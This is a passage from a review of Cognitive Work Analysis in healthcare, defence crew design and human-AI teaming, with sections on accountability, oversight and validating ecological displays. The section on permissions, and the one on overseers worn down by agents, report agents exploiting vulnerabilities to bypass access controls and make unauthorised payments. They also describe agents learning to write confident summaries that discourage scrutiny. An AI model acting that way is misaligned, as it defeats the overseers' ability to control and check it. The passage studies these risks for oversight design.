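The study ended with requirements, and nobody built or tested the display. Krupp and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which displays informed by work domain analysis helped intensive-care and emergency nurses detect changes in patients better than existing records did. Those results are encouraging, but the displays had different purposes. The new requirements also come only from nurses, and only from two units that already had mobility programmes. In units where nobody gets patients up, the main obstacle may be something other than a lack of information.

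### Remote guidance during surgery

In Sweden, Aminoff, Meijer and colleagues (2021) used the method to prepare hospitals for teleguidance, a video service that lets an expert at a university hospital advise a doctor elsewhere during endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography (ERCP). In this difficult procedure, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the mouth to treat the ducts of the liver and pancreas. After a successful trial with one regional clinic, the service was about to expand to four more hospitals. *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service* examined how differences between the hospitals might affect the service.

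The study drew on observations of the work and interviews with ten ERCP specialists, five assistants, three technical staff and two administrators at five hospitals. Drawing a boundary for the analysis was hard. The operating theatre would have been a neat boundary, but it would have excluded budgets, staffing and training, which all affect what happens inside. Dividing the hospital by department did not work either, because senior doctors and nurses also manage, teach and do research, and the university hospital reorganised during the study.

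The researchers eventually built three abstraction hierarchies for the same work, one each for treatment, administration (which provides staff, rooms and money) and development (training, research and quality improvement). Development does not match any department, and much of it takes place during treatment, for instance when a specialist takes extra time to let a less experienced colleague handle the instruments.

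Tracing the links between levels helped them predict several problems:

- At two hospitals, staff would have to fetch a cart with the video equipment, set it up and connect it. Assistants who are already busy might come to resent the service.
- The remote expert could miss something that is obvious to the people in the room.
- Doctors disagree about when ERCP is appropriate, especially for dying patients, and such disagreements could come up during a procedure.
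- A hospital under pressure to be efficient might not give staff time to get used to the service, although its main benefits, such as better training, would take time to appear.

The predictions are specific enough that a hospital could act on them, for instance by keeping the cart in the operating theatre or assigning someone to set it up. But neither paper tests them against what happened later. A simple test would be to check whether hospitals where staff had to fetch the cart used teleguidance less often.

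Aminoff and Meijer call the models of the setting objective, while Aminoff and colleagues say that an abstraction hierarchy cannot be objectively correct or complete. The second view is more convincing, because the three hierarchies took three rounds of modelling to produce and another team might have divided the work differently.

### Ordering systems, monitors and robots

*A Cognitive Work Analysis of Physician Ordering in Pediatric Inpatient Medicine Teams* (Lin, 2010) covers all five phases of CWA, more than most healthcare studies do. Lin used documents, observations and interviews, with 46 participants, to study how doctors at Seattle Children's Hospital order drugs, tests and other care. The doctors worked in teams and were often interrupted, whereas ordering software typically assumes that one person works through a series of steps.

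In the strategies analysis, doctors carrying out care plans set their priorities either by patient or by task. A screen that opens one patient's record at a time suits the first strategy but could slow a doctor who wants to place every patient's urgent orders first. Lin used the analysis to develop system requirements and sketch screens for managing patients' care, the doctor's own time, the team and teaching.

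A badly designed monitor can hide information that an expert needs. *Healthcare information systems* (Lintern and Motavalli, 2018) describes a computer-based monitor for heart surgery that replaced four separate devices. When a surgeon lifted the heart to feel its blood vessels, the patient's blood pressure could fall rapidly, and the surgeon relied on the anaesthetist to call out the figures. The old equipment displayed a waveform on which the anaesthetist could easily see the drop, but the new monitor displayed numbers by default, and these changed too slowly to keep up with it.

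A model of the body would show that lifting the heart affects blood pressure, but not how quickly the reading on the monitor changes. The designers could have learned this by watching an operation or by modelling the monitor separately, as Mazaeva and Bisantz did with their automated camera.

Lintern and Motavalli also describe software that scheduled patient evacuations for the US military. It produced better schedules for large problems, and with less effort. However, making schedules by hand had taught staff which aircraft and crews were available and where conflicts might arise. With the software, they no longer learned this, so they were poorly prepared when an urgent patient forced them to change the plan. A hospital that automates the allocation of intensive-care beds could have the same problem.

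These two cases show why designers should study the work before they automate it, but they are not evidence for CWA in particular. Lintern and Motavalli use them to recommend decision-centred design, which starts from experts' accounts of difficult incidents.

A search found no CWA studies of surgical robots. The closest was Lusty's (2021) *Understanding decision making in robotic surgery*, which combines a survey with a cognitive task analysis of robotic prostate removal. Cognitive task analysis can help identify the decisions surgeons must learn. A work domain analysis would also cover the patient's body, the robot's limits and the rest of the team, all of which matter if the robot fails and the surgeon has to continue without it.

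### AI suggestions in the medical record

*Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making* (Mehri, 2025), a University of Waterloo thesis supervised by Catherine Burns, applies decision ladders to AI in primary care. It reanalyses interviews that Krizia Francisco conducted with 14 Ontario clinicians for another project. The clinicians considered two imaginary patients, a 29-year-old with severe anxiety and a 48-year-old with a suspected urinary tract infection. They first described how they would handle each visit with an ordinary electronic record, then went through the same visits with a mock-up in which AI had filled in parts of the record. The mock-up showed a numerical confidence score with the AI's suggestions and let the clinician approve, edit or decline them.

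With the ordinary record, the clinicians took more steps for the anxious patient. They listened longer, looked through the patient's history and weighed different treatments. For the infection, they took more shortcuts, such as skipping the urine test result or prescribing the antibiotic that had worked last time.

The AI made the anxious patient's visit more demanding in some ways, because clinicians had to check whether its suggestions matched their own judgement and whether it had enough data, and work out what the confidence score meant. They were happier to let it write notes and prepare referrals. Some wanted to keep it out of the conversation with the patient and use it only before or after the visit.

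For the infection, clinicians trusted the AI more and took new shortcuts, such as accepting the suggested antibiotic without thoroughly reassessing the patient. This is efficient when the infection is straightforward. With the ordinary record, clinicians slowed down if the patient was male or pregnant or might have kidney stones. A safer design might therefore show these warning signs next to the suggested antibiotic and have the clinician rule them out before approving it. Rasmussen and Goodstein similarly recommended that power plant displays discourage experienced operators from rushing into risky actions.

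The comparison with the ordinary record is weak because the clinicians always saw the AI version second, after thinking through the same two patients. They may have taken shortcuts partly because they remembered their earlier answers. They described what they would do with a mock-up, so the study cannot show whether they would catch a wrong suggestion during a busy clinic. Mehri treats the counts of shortcuts as exploratory and recommends studying cases of medium difficulty.

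Other research supports the concern about extra work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reports that evidence on clinicians' mental workload is still sparse. It describes a tool for predicting sepsis in children that increased perceived workload and alert fatigue, and software for reading prostate scans that improved diagnosis without reducing radiologists' workload.

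Confidence scores can also be useful for one task and confusing for another. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), a review of interview studies and similar research, found that clinicians liked percentages when they were deciding which patients to see first, but that such figures tended to confuse them when they were deciding how to treat one patient. Designers could use a decision ladder to ask what a percentage would contribute at each step, such as the alert or the choice between treatments.

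### How far the applications went

Most of these projects stopped before anyone could find out whether the analysis improved care.

| Application | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring anaesthetised patients (Hajdukiewicz and colleagues) | Published research, discussions, observations, simulator sessions | Model, with ideas for training and displays |
| Moving intensive-care patients (Krupp and colleagues) | 20 nurses, 32 hours of observation, documents | Model and display requirements |
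| Remote surgical guidance (Aminoff and colleagues) | 20 interviews at five hospitals, observations | Three models and predictions about an existing service |
| Treatment with medical records (St-Maurice and Burns) | Eight experts, textbooks and standards, one week's check in practice | Model |
| Ordering in a children's hospital (Lin) | 46 participants, observations, documents | Requirements and screen sketches |
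| AI in primary care records (Mehri) | Interviews with 14 clinicians about a mock-up | Decision ladders and design recommendations |

Hospitals and clinics already used several of these technologies, including teleguidance, ordering software and electronic records, but these had been developed before the analyses. The two displays that Krupp and colleagues cite progressed no further than comparisons with existing records.

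Projects that use simpler methods sometimes reach a prototype sooner. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight perfusionists, who run the machine that does the work of a patient's heart and lungs during surgery. They interviewed six, showed rough designs to four and tested an interactive prototype with five. Participants completed 84 per cent of the test tasks. They preferred a decision tree as the explanation for a recommendation over a table of probabilities or a description of what would have to change for a different action to be right. Clinical experts had written the "AI" recommendations by hand, so the test evaluated the interface but could not show how people would respond to a real system's mistakes.

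### What the analysis adds to interviews and workflow maps

CWA takes considerable effort, so it should reveal needs that interviews or a workflow map would miss. The healthcare studies provide little direct evidence that it does, because their models are based largely on interviews and workflow maps.

Krupp and colleagues refined their model using what the nurses told them, and the nurses had already mentioned most of the needs that became requirements. Before they built their hierarchies, Aminoff and colleagues drew a service blueprint, which maps the phases and tasks in the work. A careful map of the preparations would probably have included fetching the cart. St-Maurice and Burns turned two workflow diagrams directly into the middle level of their hierarchy. Lin's four groups of screen designs match four themes from a separate analysis of the observations and interviews.

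Mehri's thesis comes closest to a comparison because it analyses the same interviews in two ways, with decision ladders and by sorting what people said into themes. Both analyses found that clinicians sometimes skipped the urine test result. The ladders showed more clearly where in the decision this happened and what came next, but they did not uncover the shortcut by themselves. The same person did both analyses, so the findings of one could have influenced the other.

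Researchers can also find constraints without CWA. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied how clinicians use information from AI by observing and questioning care teams at work and asking clinicians to think aloud. It found that changing priorities and the constraints of the setting shaped clinicians' decisions. A CWA analyst would look for the same influences.

The models seem to help researchers connect what they hear. One brought together ten sources that feed into a decision about moving a patient, without any single nurse having to list them all. The hierarchy for training and research is probably the best example of something a workflow map would miss. A map of one ERCP procedure could show a specialist pausing to teach, but it would have no obvious place for who pays for that time or whether the hospital values it. The interviews covered these subjects, so the models have less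 of an advantage over interviews than over workflow maps.

A hospital with little time could start with interviews and a workflow map, sort the findings into the five levels of the abstraction hierarchy, and go back to staff wherever a "why?" or "how?" has no answer. To test whether the hierarchy is worth building, analysts could list their requirements beforehand and count how many new ones it adds. They could also ask clinicians which requirements matter most, without telling them where each one came from.

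## Applying the method to new technology and to AI that learns

Designers of a first-of-a-kind system, a planned system with no existing equivalent, have no current workers to study, whereas the analysts who studied hospitals could watch nurses and interview surgeons. Where AI systems that learn their behaviour from data will share the work, analysts also cannot write down in advance what those systems will do.

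### Work that nobody does yet

Techniques for designing a team usually start by analyzing the team's work. Some rely on observing the work, which is impossible before the system exists. Others rely on listing the tasks in order. Naikar gives three reasons why nobody can complete such a list for a first-of-a-kind system: many technical details are still undecided, people invent new ways of working as they get used to new equipment, and nobody will foresee some events.

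Even an excellent record of existing work can mislead a designer. Edwin Hutchins recorded step by step how a team of naval navigators worked out their ship's position. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the team reorganised the task so much that the record no longer fitted. Naikar and colleagues use this case to show that a description of work covers only the events that somebody observed. It also covers only the equipment in use at the time. A tool built to support people's present habits changes those habits, and its designers then have to start again.

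Analysts can identify many constraints early in a design. An air force knows what it wants an aircraft for before it chooses a manufacturer, and the same physical laws will apply to fuel and radar in the new aircraft as in the old ones. But the lower levels of an early model are less certain than the upper ones. Until somebody chooses the sensors and computers, the entries for physical objects and what they can do are partly guesses, and the analyst has to revise them as the design develops.

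In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) start with a thorough task analysis of the existing work, rather than with constraints, and then design the roles of people and AI. They want people to have a meaningful role that does not make them complacent or erode their skills. Starting this way is sensible when AI will take over part of an existing job, because the staff can explain what the job involves. It does not work for a job that does not exist yet, because there is no current work to analyse.

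### A crew for an aircraft on paper

Around 2000, the Australian government was planning to buy an airborne early warning and control aircraft, which carries a radar and a crew who track other aircraft and direct friendly fighters. The aircraft existed only as a concept, with no prototype, mock-up or simulator. Its technology was so far ahead of existing aircraft that a crew on an older type could not stand in for its crew.

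Naikar and three colleagues used the initial phases of CWA to model what the work would demand of the crew. They then designed a team that could share these demands in several ways. Its size, its levels of hierarchy and its members' responsibilities could all change during a mission. One version had seven people:

- a mission commander
- a deputy mission commander, who could also control fighters or do general surveillance
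- one person for electronic support and one to manage the sensors, both of whom could also do general surveillance
- three people who could each control fighters or do general surveillance

The deputy shields the commander from administrative duties when there are too many. At other times, the deputy can take on other work or act as a spare crew member so colleagues can rest longer. If each of the six people below the commander does one job at a time, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of jobs. Some would be useless, such as having all six do general surveillance while fighters wait for directions, but the crew could adapt to a wide range of missions without a separate plan for each.

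The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design. The analysis also led to changes in the aircraft's technical specifications to support this crew better. These changes cost the government nothing because they came before it signed a contract with the manufacturer. This is probably the best practical argument for analysing constraints early, since a method that needed a working aircraft could have found the same problems only when they were expensive to fix.

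The case does not show that the crew design was good. Military experts judged it suitable and better than the alternatives they had considered, but they had not seen the aircraft either, and the Defence Department took precautions in case they were wrong. Naikar acknowledges that no experiment showed that the design was effective or better than one produced by another technique. Flying the finished aircraft would not prove the design good, because good displays might help a crew do well despite a mediocre team design.

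### The case for collaboration

That crew was entirely human, but in 2023 Naikar and colleagues extended the argument to teams that include AI. They proposed that in complex settings such as emergency management, people and AI will increasingly need to collaborate, instead of people monitoring machines and stepping in when something goes wrong. They meant that people and machines should solve problems jointly, sometimes working on the same task at once and sometimes passing it back and forth. They did not mean that AI has the qualities of a human teammate.

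When events are unpredictable, people have to adjust or abandon their plans, and a fixed division of work soon stops fitting the situation. A central planner rarely has the time or information to keep revising it. Naikar and colleagues therefore want human-AI systems to organise themselves, as aircraft carrier crews do. This goes further than adaptive automation, in which designers decide beforehand which tasks the machine will take over and under what conditions.

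They also argue that the familiar levels of automation are based on a doubtful account of problem solving, in which a machine produces options and a person picks one. In a study of military transport planning, the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances and the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the settings used to generate the options and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone.

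An invented example of ambulance dispatch shows what Naikar and colleagues have in mind. One caller has a broken leg and another is having a heart attack. The software sends the nearest first-aid crew to the broken leg and the nearest crew that can perform resuscitation to the heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack than the resuscitation crew is, and sends both there so that the first-aid crew can help until the other arrives. Later, a colleague mentions a blocked road, and the dispatcher suggests a detour to a driver. At the blockage, the driver sees a way round through a golf course and takes it, and the software calculates a new route from there. The final route was unplanned and resulted from choices by the dispatcher, the driver and the software.

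The example is persuasive partly because every change people make in it is an improvement. People also interfere when they should not, as participants in the Delft air traffic experiment did.

### What has changed since 2023

When Naikar and colleagues wrote their paper, AI could beat people at some well-defined tasks, but they described general-purpose systems as "still in their infancy". As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and work both alone and in large teams.

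This progress strengthens one part of the argument. Naikar and colleagues pointed out that Go and chess grandmasters sometimes could not tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. A person in that position cannot sensibly approve or veto what the machine proposes. Software developers can at least run an agent's code against tests, but a dispatcher has no such quick check on a plan to move ambulances across a city.

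The argument looks weaker where Naikar and colleagues expect that people will always be able to see, hear or know some things that machines cannot. These things may become fewer as machines take on more kinds of work, so designers should not count on any particular human advantage lasting.

The driver's advantage in the ambulance example is more likely to last because it comes from being at the scene. Of the six criteria for dividing work, the relevant one is access to information, not competence. Better reasoning alone would not remove the advantage, but a camera on the ambulance might.

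### Who answers for the outcome

Suppose the ambulance gets stuck on the golf course and the patient dies. The software, the dispatcher, the dispatcher's colleague and the driver all contributed to the route, and investigators would want to know who had the authority to approve it. Software cannot be held accountable, so people must keep the final say over some decisions, however collaborative the rest of the work becomes. The European Union's AI Act also treats effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system, as a main safeguard.

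This is a serious objection to replacing supervision with collaboration. The carrier crews could organise themselves safely partly because the formal chain of command remained in place, so every sailor who made a decision could be held to account afterwards. Naikar and colleagues say they do not directly address the wider ethical debates about AI, and their ambulance example does not specify who is in charge.

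But giving someone the final say is not enough. Dettling and colleagues (2026), who study autonomous AI in safety-critical control work, describe a mismatch in which people stay responsible for decisions they may no longer understand or be able to influence. Some safety researchers call such a person a "liability sink", because that person absorbs the blame for what the system did. Collaboration could help, since someone who has worked on a decision is better able to explain it. The two views are therefore compatible if the organisation settles in advance who has authority over which decisions.

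Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, use CWA to find out where that authority belongs. They start from the position that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system, so designers have to build human oversight into the organisation that uses it. Their case study is a human-agent team in which AI schedules road maintenance.

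Baber and colleagues found that the AI operates at the levels of processes and functions in the abstraction hierarchy, and from there influences the system's values. An ordinary tool would appear at the bottom, with the diggers and traffic cones. For example, a schedule that closes a main road for one week instead of closing one lane for a month accepts a short, severe disruption to avoid a long, mild one. Whoever makes the schedule decides how to weigh the two, even if the software presents the result as a timetable.

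Somebody therefore has to check those priorities, and none of the existing jobs included that task. Baber and colleagues suggest two solutions. The people who manage road traffic could also schedule maintenance, or the highway engineers could have a new role for someone who works with the AI and confirms its schedule. Either would probably require more coordination with everyone else. Their conclusion that oversight needs new tasks or roles follows from the analysis, because a supervisor cannot check a trade-off as a side effect of a job that never involved it. The conclusion is also consistent with the warning about the substitution myth, and it adds to that warning by identifying the level of the work at which the new task lies.

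*Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes locating responsibility in more detail by marking two kinds of point on a CWA description of the system: decision points, where an agent has a choice of actions, and responsibility points, where an agent identifies the consequences of a decision. In the road example, choosing which road to close would be a decision point, and noticing that the closure cuts off a fire station would be a responsibility point. If the software makes the choice and nobody is assigned to look for the consequences, the analyst has found a gap in responsibility.

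Agents can also have goals that conflict with the team's. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, simulated four software agents navigating a maze. One agent led, one collected tokens, one tried to pass through gates, and a fourth, neutral agent followed the leader and freed trapped teammates. The team's goal was for everyone to escape by the shortest route, but the collector could serve its own goal by taking a detour for tokens.

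The researchers used an abstraction hierarchy to define the team's values, such as taking little time and collecting many tokens, and the fourth phase of CWA to assign actions to roles. They then defined an agent's "integrity" as not violating any of these values. This definition is hard to apply because the values can conflict. The collector cannot always both maximise tokens and minimise time, so someone has to decide how much delay a token is worth.

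The researchers also scored each agent from 0 (unable) to 3 (able without help) on four functions. The collector and the neutral agent scored highest, with 9 out of 12 each. Only the collector could gather tokens, so that function had no backup. The scores reflect the researchers' own assumptions, and the team included no people. The paper also reports that trust rose and fell during the mission, but gives no figures to support this.

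The maze paper treats a failed mission as a failure of both people and machines, with accountability shared between them. The 2026 paper rules out giving responsibility to the AI. The later position is more useful to organisations, because they have to name someone who can change the system after a failure.

### A machine that follows no known law

The range line on a drone display and the triangles in the air traffic diagram come from equations, but the analyst has no such equation for the behaviour of a learning system. Engineers choose the system's structure and training data, but the patterns it finds in the data determine what it does. Naikar and colleagues note that such a system may meet conditions unlike those in its training data, and that the most important causes in a crisis may depend on situations too rare for it to have learned.

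Analysts can also use CWA for work that depends more on intentions than on physics, such as hospital work. An analyst can ask a nurse why a patient is still in bed and will usually get a useful answer. Asking an AI agent for its reasons is less reliable because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the reasoning it gives may not reflect what drove its actions.

The analyst can still model what the AI works on. An ambulance needs the same time to cross a city whether a person or a program sends it, and a display can show that time next to the program's plan. This is a reason to keep a learning system out of the work domain model and treat it as an actor. The model is supposed to contain relatively permanent properties, and Amelink put only fixed automation in it, whereas a learning system may behave differently after its next update. Any record of what the system can do should therefore state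 the version and the test conditions, and the analyst should review it after each update.

A model of purposes and values can also reveal problems with automation without explaining its inner workings. Zhang and Lintern (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, found that automated driving does not clearly support the main values of driving. They could reach this conclusion by asking what the automation contributes to driving, which does not require a law that predicts everything it does.

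Some constraints make an action impossible, and others only make it unacceptable. A trained nurse will normally respect both kinds, but a learning system is certain to follow only those that something outside it enforces. The analyst therefore has to identify what would enforce each constraint. The table does this for AI that schedules road maintenance. The engineer's role comes from Baber and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrations.

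| Constraint | Example | What holds the AI to it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the roads safe and traffic moving | Training and testing make it likely; people have to judge the results |
| Resources | Ten repair crews and a fixed budget | Crews cannot be in two places, and simple software can reject a schedule that needs them to be |
| Permissions | The AI may propose a road closure but not order one | Access controls, if they work |
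| Roles | An engineer confirms the schedule | The engineer's time, knowledge and authority to refuse |

Permissions can fail, even though they look like the firmest of these limits that a designer can choose freely. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents might exploit software vulnerabilities and make unauthorised payments. An agent that exploits a vulnerability could get round the access controls meant to contain it. Naikar and colleagues rely on actors committing to a system's basic constraints when they depart from procedures. Designers cannot take that commitment for granted with AI, so a permission belongs in the model as a firm limit only after somebody has tried to break it.

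*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may also fail with agents that work at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. An analyst could mark every function in the model that has irreversible effects and require a person's approval for it, but this would make the agent less independent.

### Explanations that use knowledge of the domain

Explainable AI techniques are meant to show people how an AI system reached its output. They can show which factors the system weighed, but someone who does not know the subject may be unable to tell whether those factors were good ones. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* examines this problem in peer-to-peer lending, where people lend money directly to strangers. The researchers asked expert decision makers which knowledge matters, then measured how having that knowledge affected people using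 an AI assistant.

The experiment is part of Dikmen's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The thesis reports that adding domain knowledge to explanations can improve people's performance and help them assess the explanations. It also uses decision ladders and information flow maps to show how the AI changed the way non-experts reached decisions.

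This approach does not need the missing law because it explains the domain rather than everything inside the algorithm. A lender who knows what makes a loan risky can compare the AI's reasons with that knowledge, much as an air traffic controller can compare a broadcast position with the radar. The comparison helps only if the knowledge is correct and independent of the AI. The thesis also found that designing for non-experts is complicated. People making lending decisions also have more time to think than a dispatcher does.

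### Agents that wear down their overseers

Software agents present the same difficulty as first-of-a-kind systems. They choose their own steps in many different situations, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people must therefore oversee agents while they run, but argue that the design of current agents makes this very hard.

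The person who uses an agent usually has to oversee it too, pursuing a goal while judging whether each step towards it is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them. Many agents have separate components that plan, act and evaluate, and information can get lost between them before a person sees anything. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that components' labels, such as "planner" or "critic", describe what a component should do but may not specify what it has the right to decide. The diagram of work organisation possibilities lists the work each actor could do, so an analyst using it would have to add those rights.

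*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documented the shortcuts that software developers take to cope with overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work. They resemble the shortcuts on a decision ladder, which a designer could use to find where a shortcut would be dangerous.

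Poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers often train AI on people's reactions, so if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may teach the agents to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it.

They propose a long list of remedies, several of which correspond to constraints that a CWA analyst would already model:

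- **Bounded autonomy:** the organisation specifies what an agent may do without approval, so that people save their attention for decisions that need it.
- **Role separation:** the person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from its approval.
- **Rotation and practice:** people switch between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI so that they can still judge it.

Overseers could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and managers could plant known errors to check whether overseers notice them. Planted errors would give direct evidence of failing attention, but they are a form of staff monitoring, and a manager could misuse the results to rate performance.

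Nobody has tested all the remedies together, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. The reply is reasonable, but much of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from early studies and self-reports, so it is too soon to know how much practice will help.

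Their proposals complicate the case for collaboration. Someone who shares the work with an agent keeps more of the skill needed to judge that work, which supports Naikar and colleagues. But that person also wants the work finished, and role separation is meant to stop people with that interest from approving it. For decisions with serious consequences, an organisation may need one person to work with the AI and another to approve the result. The approver would also have to do some of the work without AI occasionally, and an analyst should count that practice as part of the job.

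## Checking the analysis and testing the design

A hospital that has paid for a Cognitive Work Analysis will want to know whether the model is right, whether another analyst would have produced a similar one, and whether the resulting design helps people work better. Each question needs its own check. If two analysts both left the hospital van out of their models of the invented blood service, the models would agree but both be wrong. A display based on a flawed model could still help people work better than a poorly designed older display.

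### Checking the model against the world

The last step of work domain analysis is to test the model against real situations. For the invented service, the analyst could collect incident reports from other drone operators and mark every object, function and priority that mattered to the people involved. Anything missing from the model is a possible gap. For example, if one crew had to warm its batteries because cold batteries run down sooner, a model with no entry for battery temperature would need one.

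Vague entries make the test too easy to pass. For example, "transport" could cover almost anything a drone does. The analyst should therefore decide what counts as a match before reading the reports.

Physical relationships allow a stricter check. The range equation for the invented drones gives a limit of 18.0 km in a 5 m/s wind, and engineers could measure the error in that figure by flying a drone with a dummy load. They cannot measure whether "medical urgency" is the right priority. The best available check for that is to give nurses from several clinics new cases and see whether they rank the cases by the model's priorities.

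### Agreement between analysts

Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues (2014), in *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram*, tested a method for strategies analysis, the third phase of CWA. They compared novice analysts' results with a reference and checked whether each analyst produced similar results on a second attempt. Individual performance was only average, but reliability and validity both improved when the researchers pooled the individual results into a group model.

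Pooling analysts' results can recover strategies that one analyst would miss. If each analyst independently finds 60 per cent of the strategies on a reference list, two analysts together find 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent, and three find about 94 per cent. Real analysts gain less because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Pooling also combines everyone's mistakes, so someone has to remove the incorrect entries. Cornelissen and colleagues recommend that analysts first work alone, then either combine their models as a group or have another analyst combine them.

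There is less evidence on work domain models. In *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, researchers who had separately modelled two similar naval combat vessels compared their abstraction hierarchies and found similarities in scope and content. The similarities are encouraging, but the ships were not identical, so a difference between the models could come from either the ships or the analysts. Some differences between models come from choices the method leaves open, such as whether sensors belong in the work domain. A better test would have several analysts model one system from the same documents and interviews.

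The second phase leaves even more to the analyst. *Two Methods for Control Task Analysis* notes that there was little guidance on the procedure and describes two methods that its authors had used successfully. Terminology can cause disagreement too. Naikar points out that in Vicente's glossary a "system" can be a whole organisation with its people and technology, a work domain, a worker or a piece of automation. Two analysts who read the word differently would start with different boundaries.

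Good figures on how long an analysis takes are harder to find. The model of patient treatment in Ontario took a year, but that was a research project on a broad subject. A hospital could get a more useful estimate by modelling one function, such as transport, and recording the hours spent on interviews, drawing and review.

### Three criteria for a design method

In 2002 Vicente proposed three criteria for judging ecological interface design (EID). Naikar applied them to ecological displays and to four Australian defence projects that used CWA for other purposes: evaluating system designs, designing teams, defining training needs and managing human error.

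| Criterion | Question | Ecological displays | The four defence projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | Can designers apply the method to a complex system? | Yes, in process control and five other fields | Yes |
| Analytical | Does it lead to information or results that existing designs or other methods missed? | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical | Do people perform better with the resulting design? | Yes, in controlled experiments, but with only one or two per field outside process control | Not tested |

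The five other fields were information retrieval, medicine, network management, aviation and military command. Naikar chose representative studies and did not attempt a complete review, so the survey does not show how often experiments failed to find a benefit.

People generally performed better with ecological displays on unusual or complex tasks and no worse on routine ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because routine tasks require little reasoning about constraints. One exception was Li's trading experiments, in which ecological displays led people to make riskier decisions.

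An ecological display usually differs from a conventional one in both its information and its graphics, so researchers had to test which helped. Some experimenters presented both displays as plain text and numbers, and people still did better with the ecological information. Others added information from the higher levels of the abstraction hierarchy in steps, and performance improved with each step. People also did better when the display grouped information by means-ends links. These results support the abstraction hierarchy itself as well as the graphics based on it, and suggest that a hospital could get some of the benefit from a cheap text display.

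### Nuclear and petrochemical operators

Many early experiments used small simulated processes, and several had students as participants. For *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) instead recruited six licensed crews from a nuclear power plant identical to the one in their simulator. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

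The study used three kinds of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, the advanced one added some graphics and small trend charts, and the third was ecological. Each crew worked through six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. In each scenario, the operators monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the problem for half an hour or more. An expert watched them and awarded up to three points for each action on a list prepared in advance.

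The ecological display had a clear advantage only when operators were monitoring before the first alarm and procedures did not cover the fault. The interaction between display, type of fault and phase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and explained 12 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers had also expected an advantage after the alarm, when operators had to solve the unfamiliar problem, but did not find one. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured the crews' situation awareness (how well they understood the state of the plant) and again found a benefit only in scenarios that procedures did not cover.

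This is good evidence for supervisors, because a fault is usually easiest to contain before it sets off an alarm. The ecological display's advantage is more impressive because the operators had only seven hours of training with the displays, and the traditional one closely resembled equipment they knew. But there were only six scores for each combination of display, fault type and phase. Operators also scored higher for following solutions that experts had written beforehand, so someone who found a different good solution might have scored badly.

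Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested three types of display by having professional operators monitor a process, diagnose faults and respond to them in an industrial simulator. One group used the displays already in service, another used an ecological display based only on work domain analysis, and a third used an ecological display that also included information from a task analysis.

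Both ecological groups finished faster and took fewer control actions than the group with the existing displays. Only the group that also had task information diagnosed faults better and scored higher on performance. A designer who has completed a work domain analysis should therefore keep the task analysis too. For the invented blood service, this could mean showing the steps of a battery change beside the range line.

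### Reviews since 2011

Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, reviewed the experiments again and concluded that ecological displays had been remarkably successful where natural laws govern the work, as in process control. Researchers had largely ignored work governed by people's intentions, such as searching for information, and had done little on displays that use sound or touch. *Integrated System Design*, another later account, supports its case for ecological displays with the same experiments as Naikar's survey.

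The blood service involves both kinds of work. How far a drone can fly in a given wind depends on physics, so a range display would be similar to displays that have done well in experiments. Which of two patients should get blood first depends on medical judgement and policy, and there is much less evidence that an ecological display would help with that decision. The hospital should test the two displays separately, because a good result for the range display could hide a poor one for the priority display.

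### Missing and noisy sensors

An ecological display often shows quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the balance between what flows into a tank and what flows out. If one of the flow sensors is missing, the designer has to estimate the balance or leave it out. If the sensors are noisy, the balance can be less accurate than any of the readings used to calculate it.

Suppose two flow meters each read about 100 litres a minute, with independent errors of typically 2 litres a minute. The error in the difference between their readings is typically √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 litres a minute. Although each meter is accurate to 2 per cent, an operator could not use this difference to spot a leak of 1 litre a minute.

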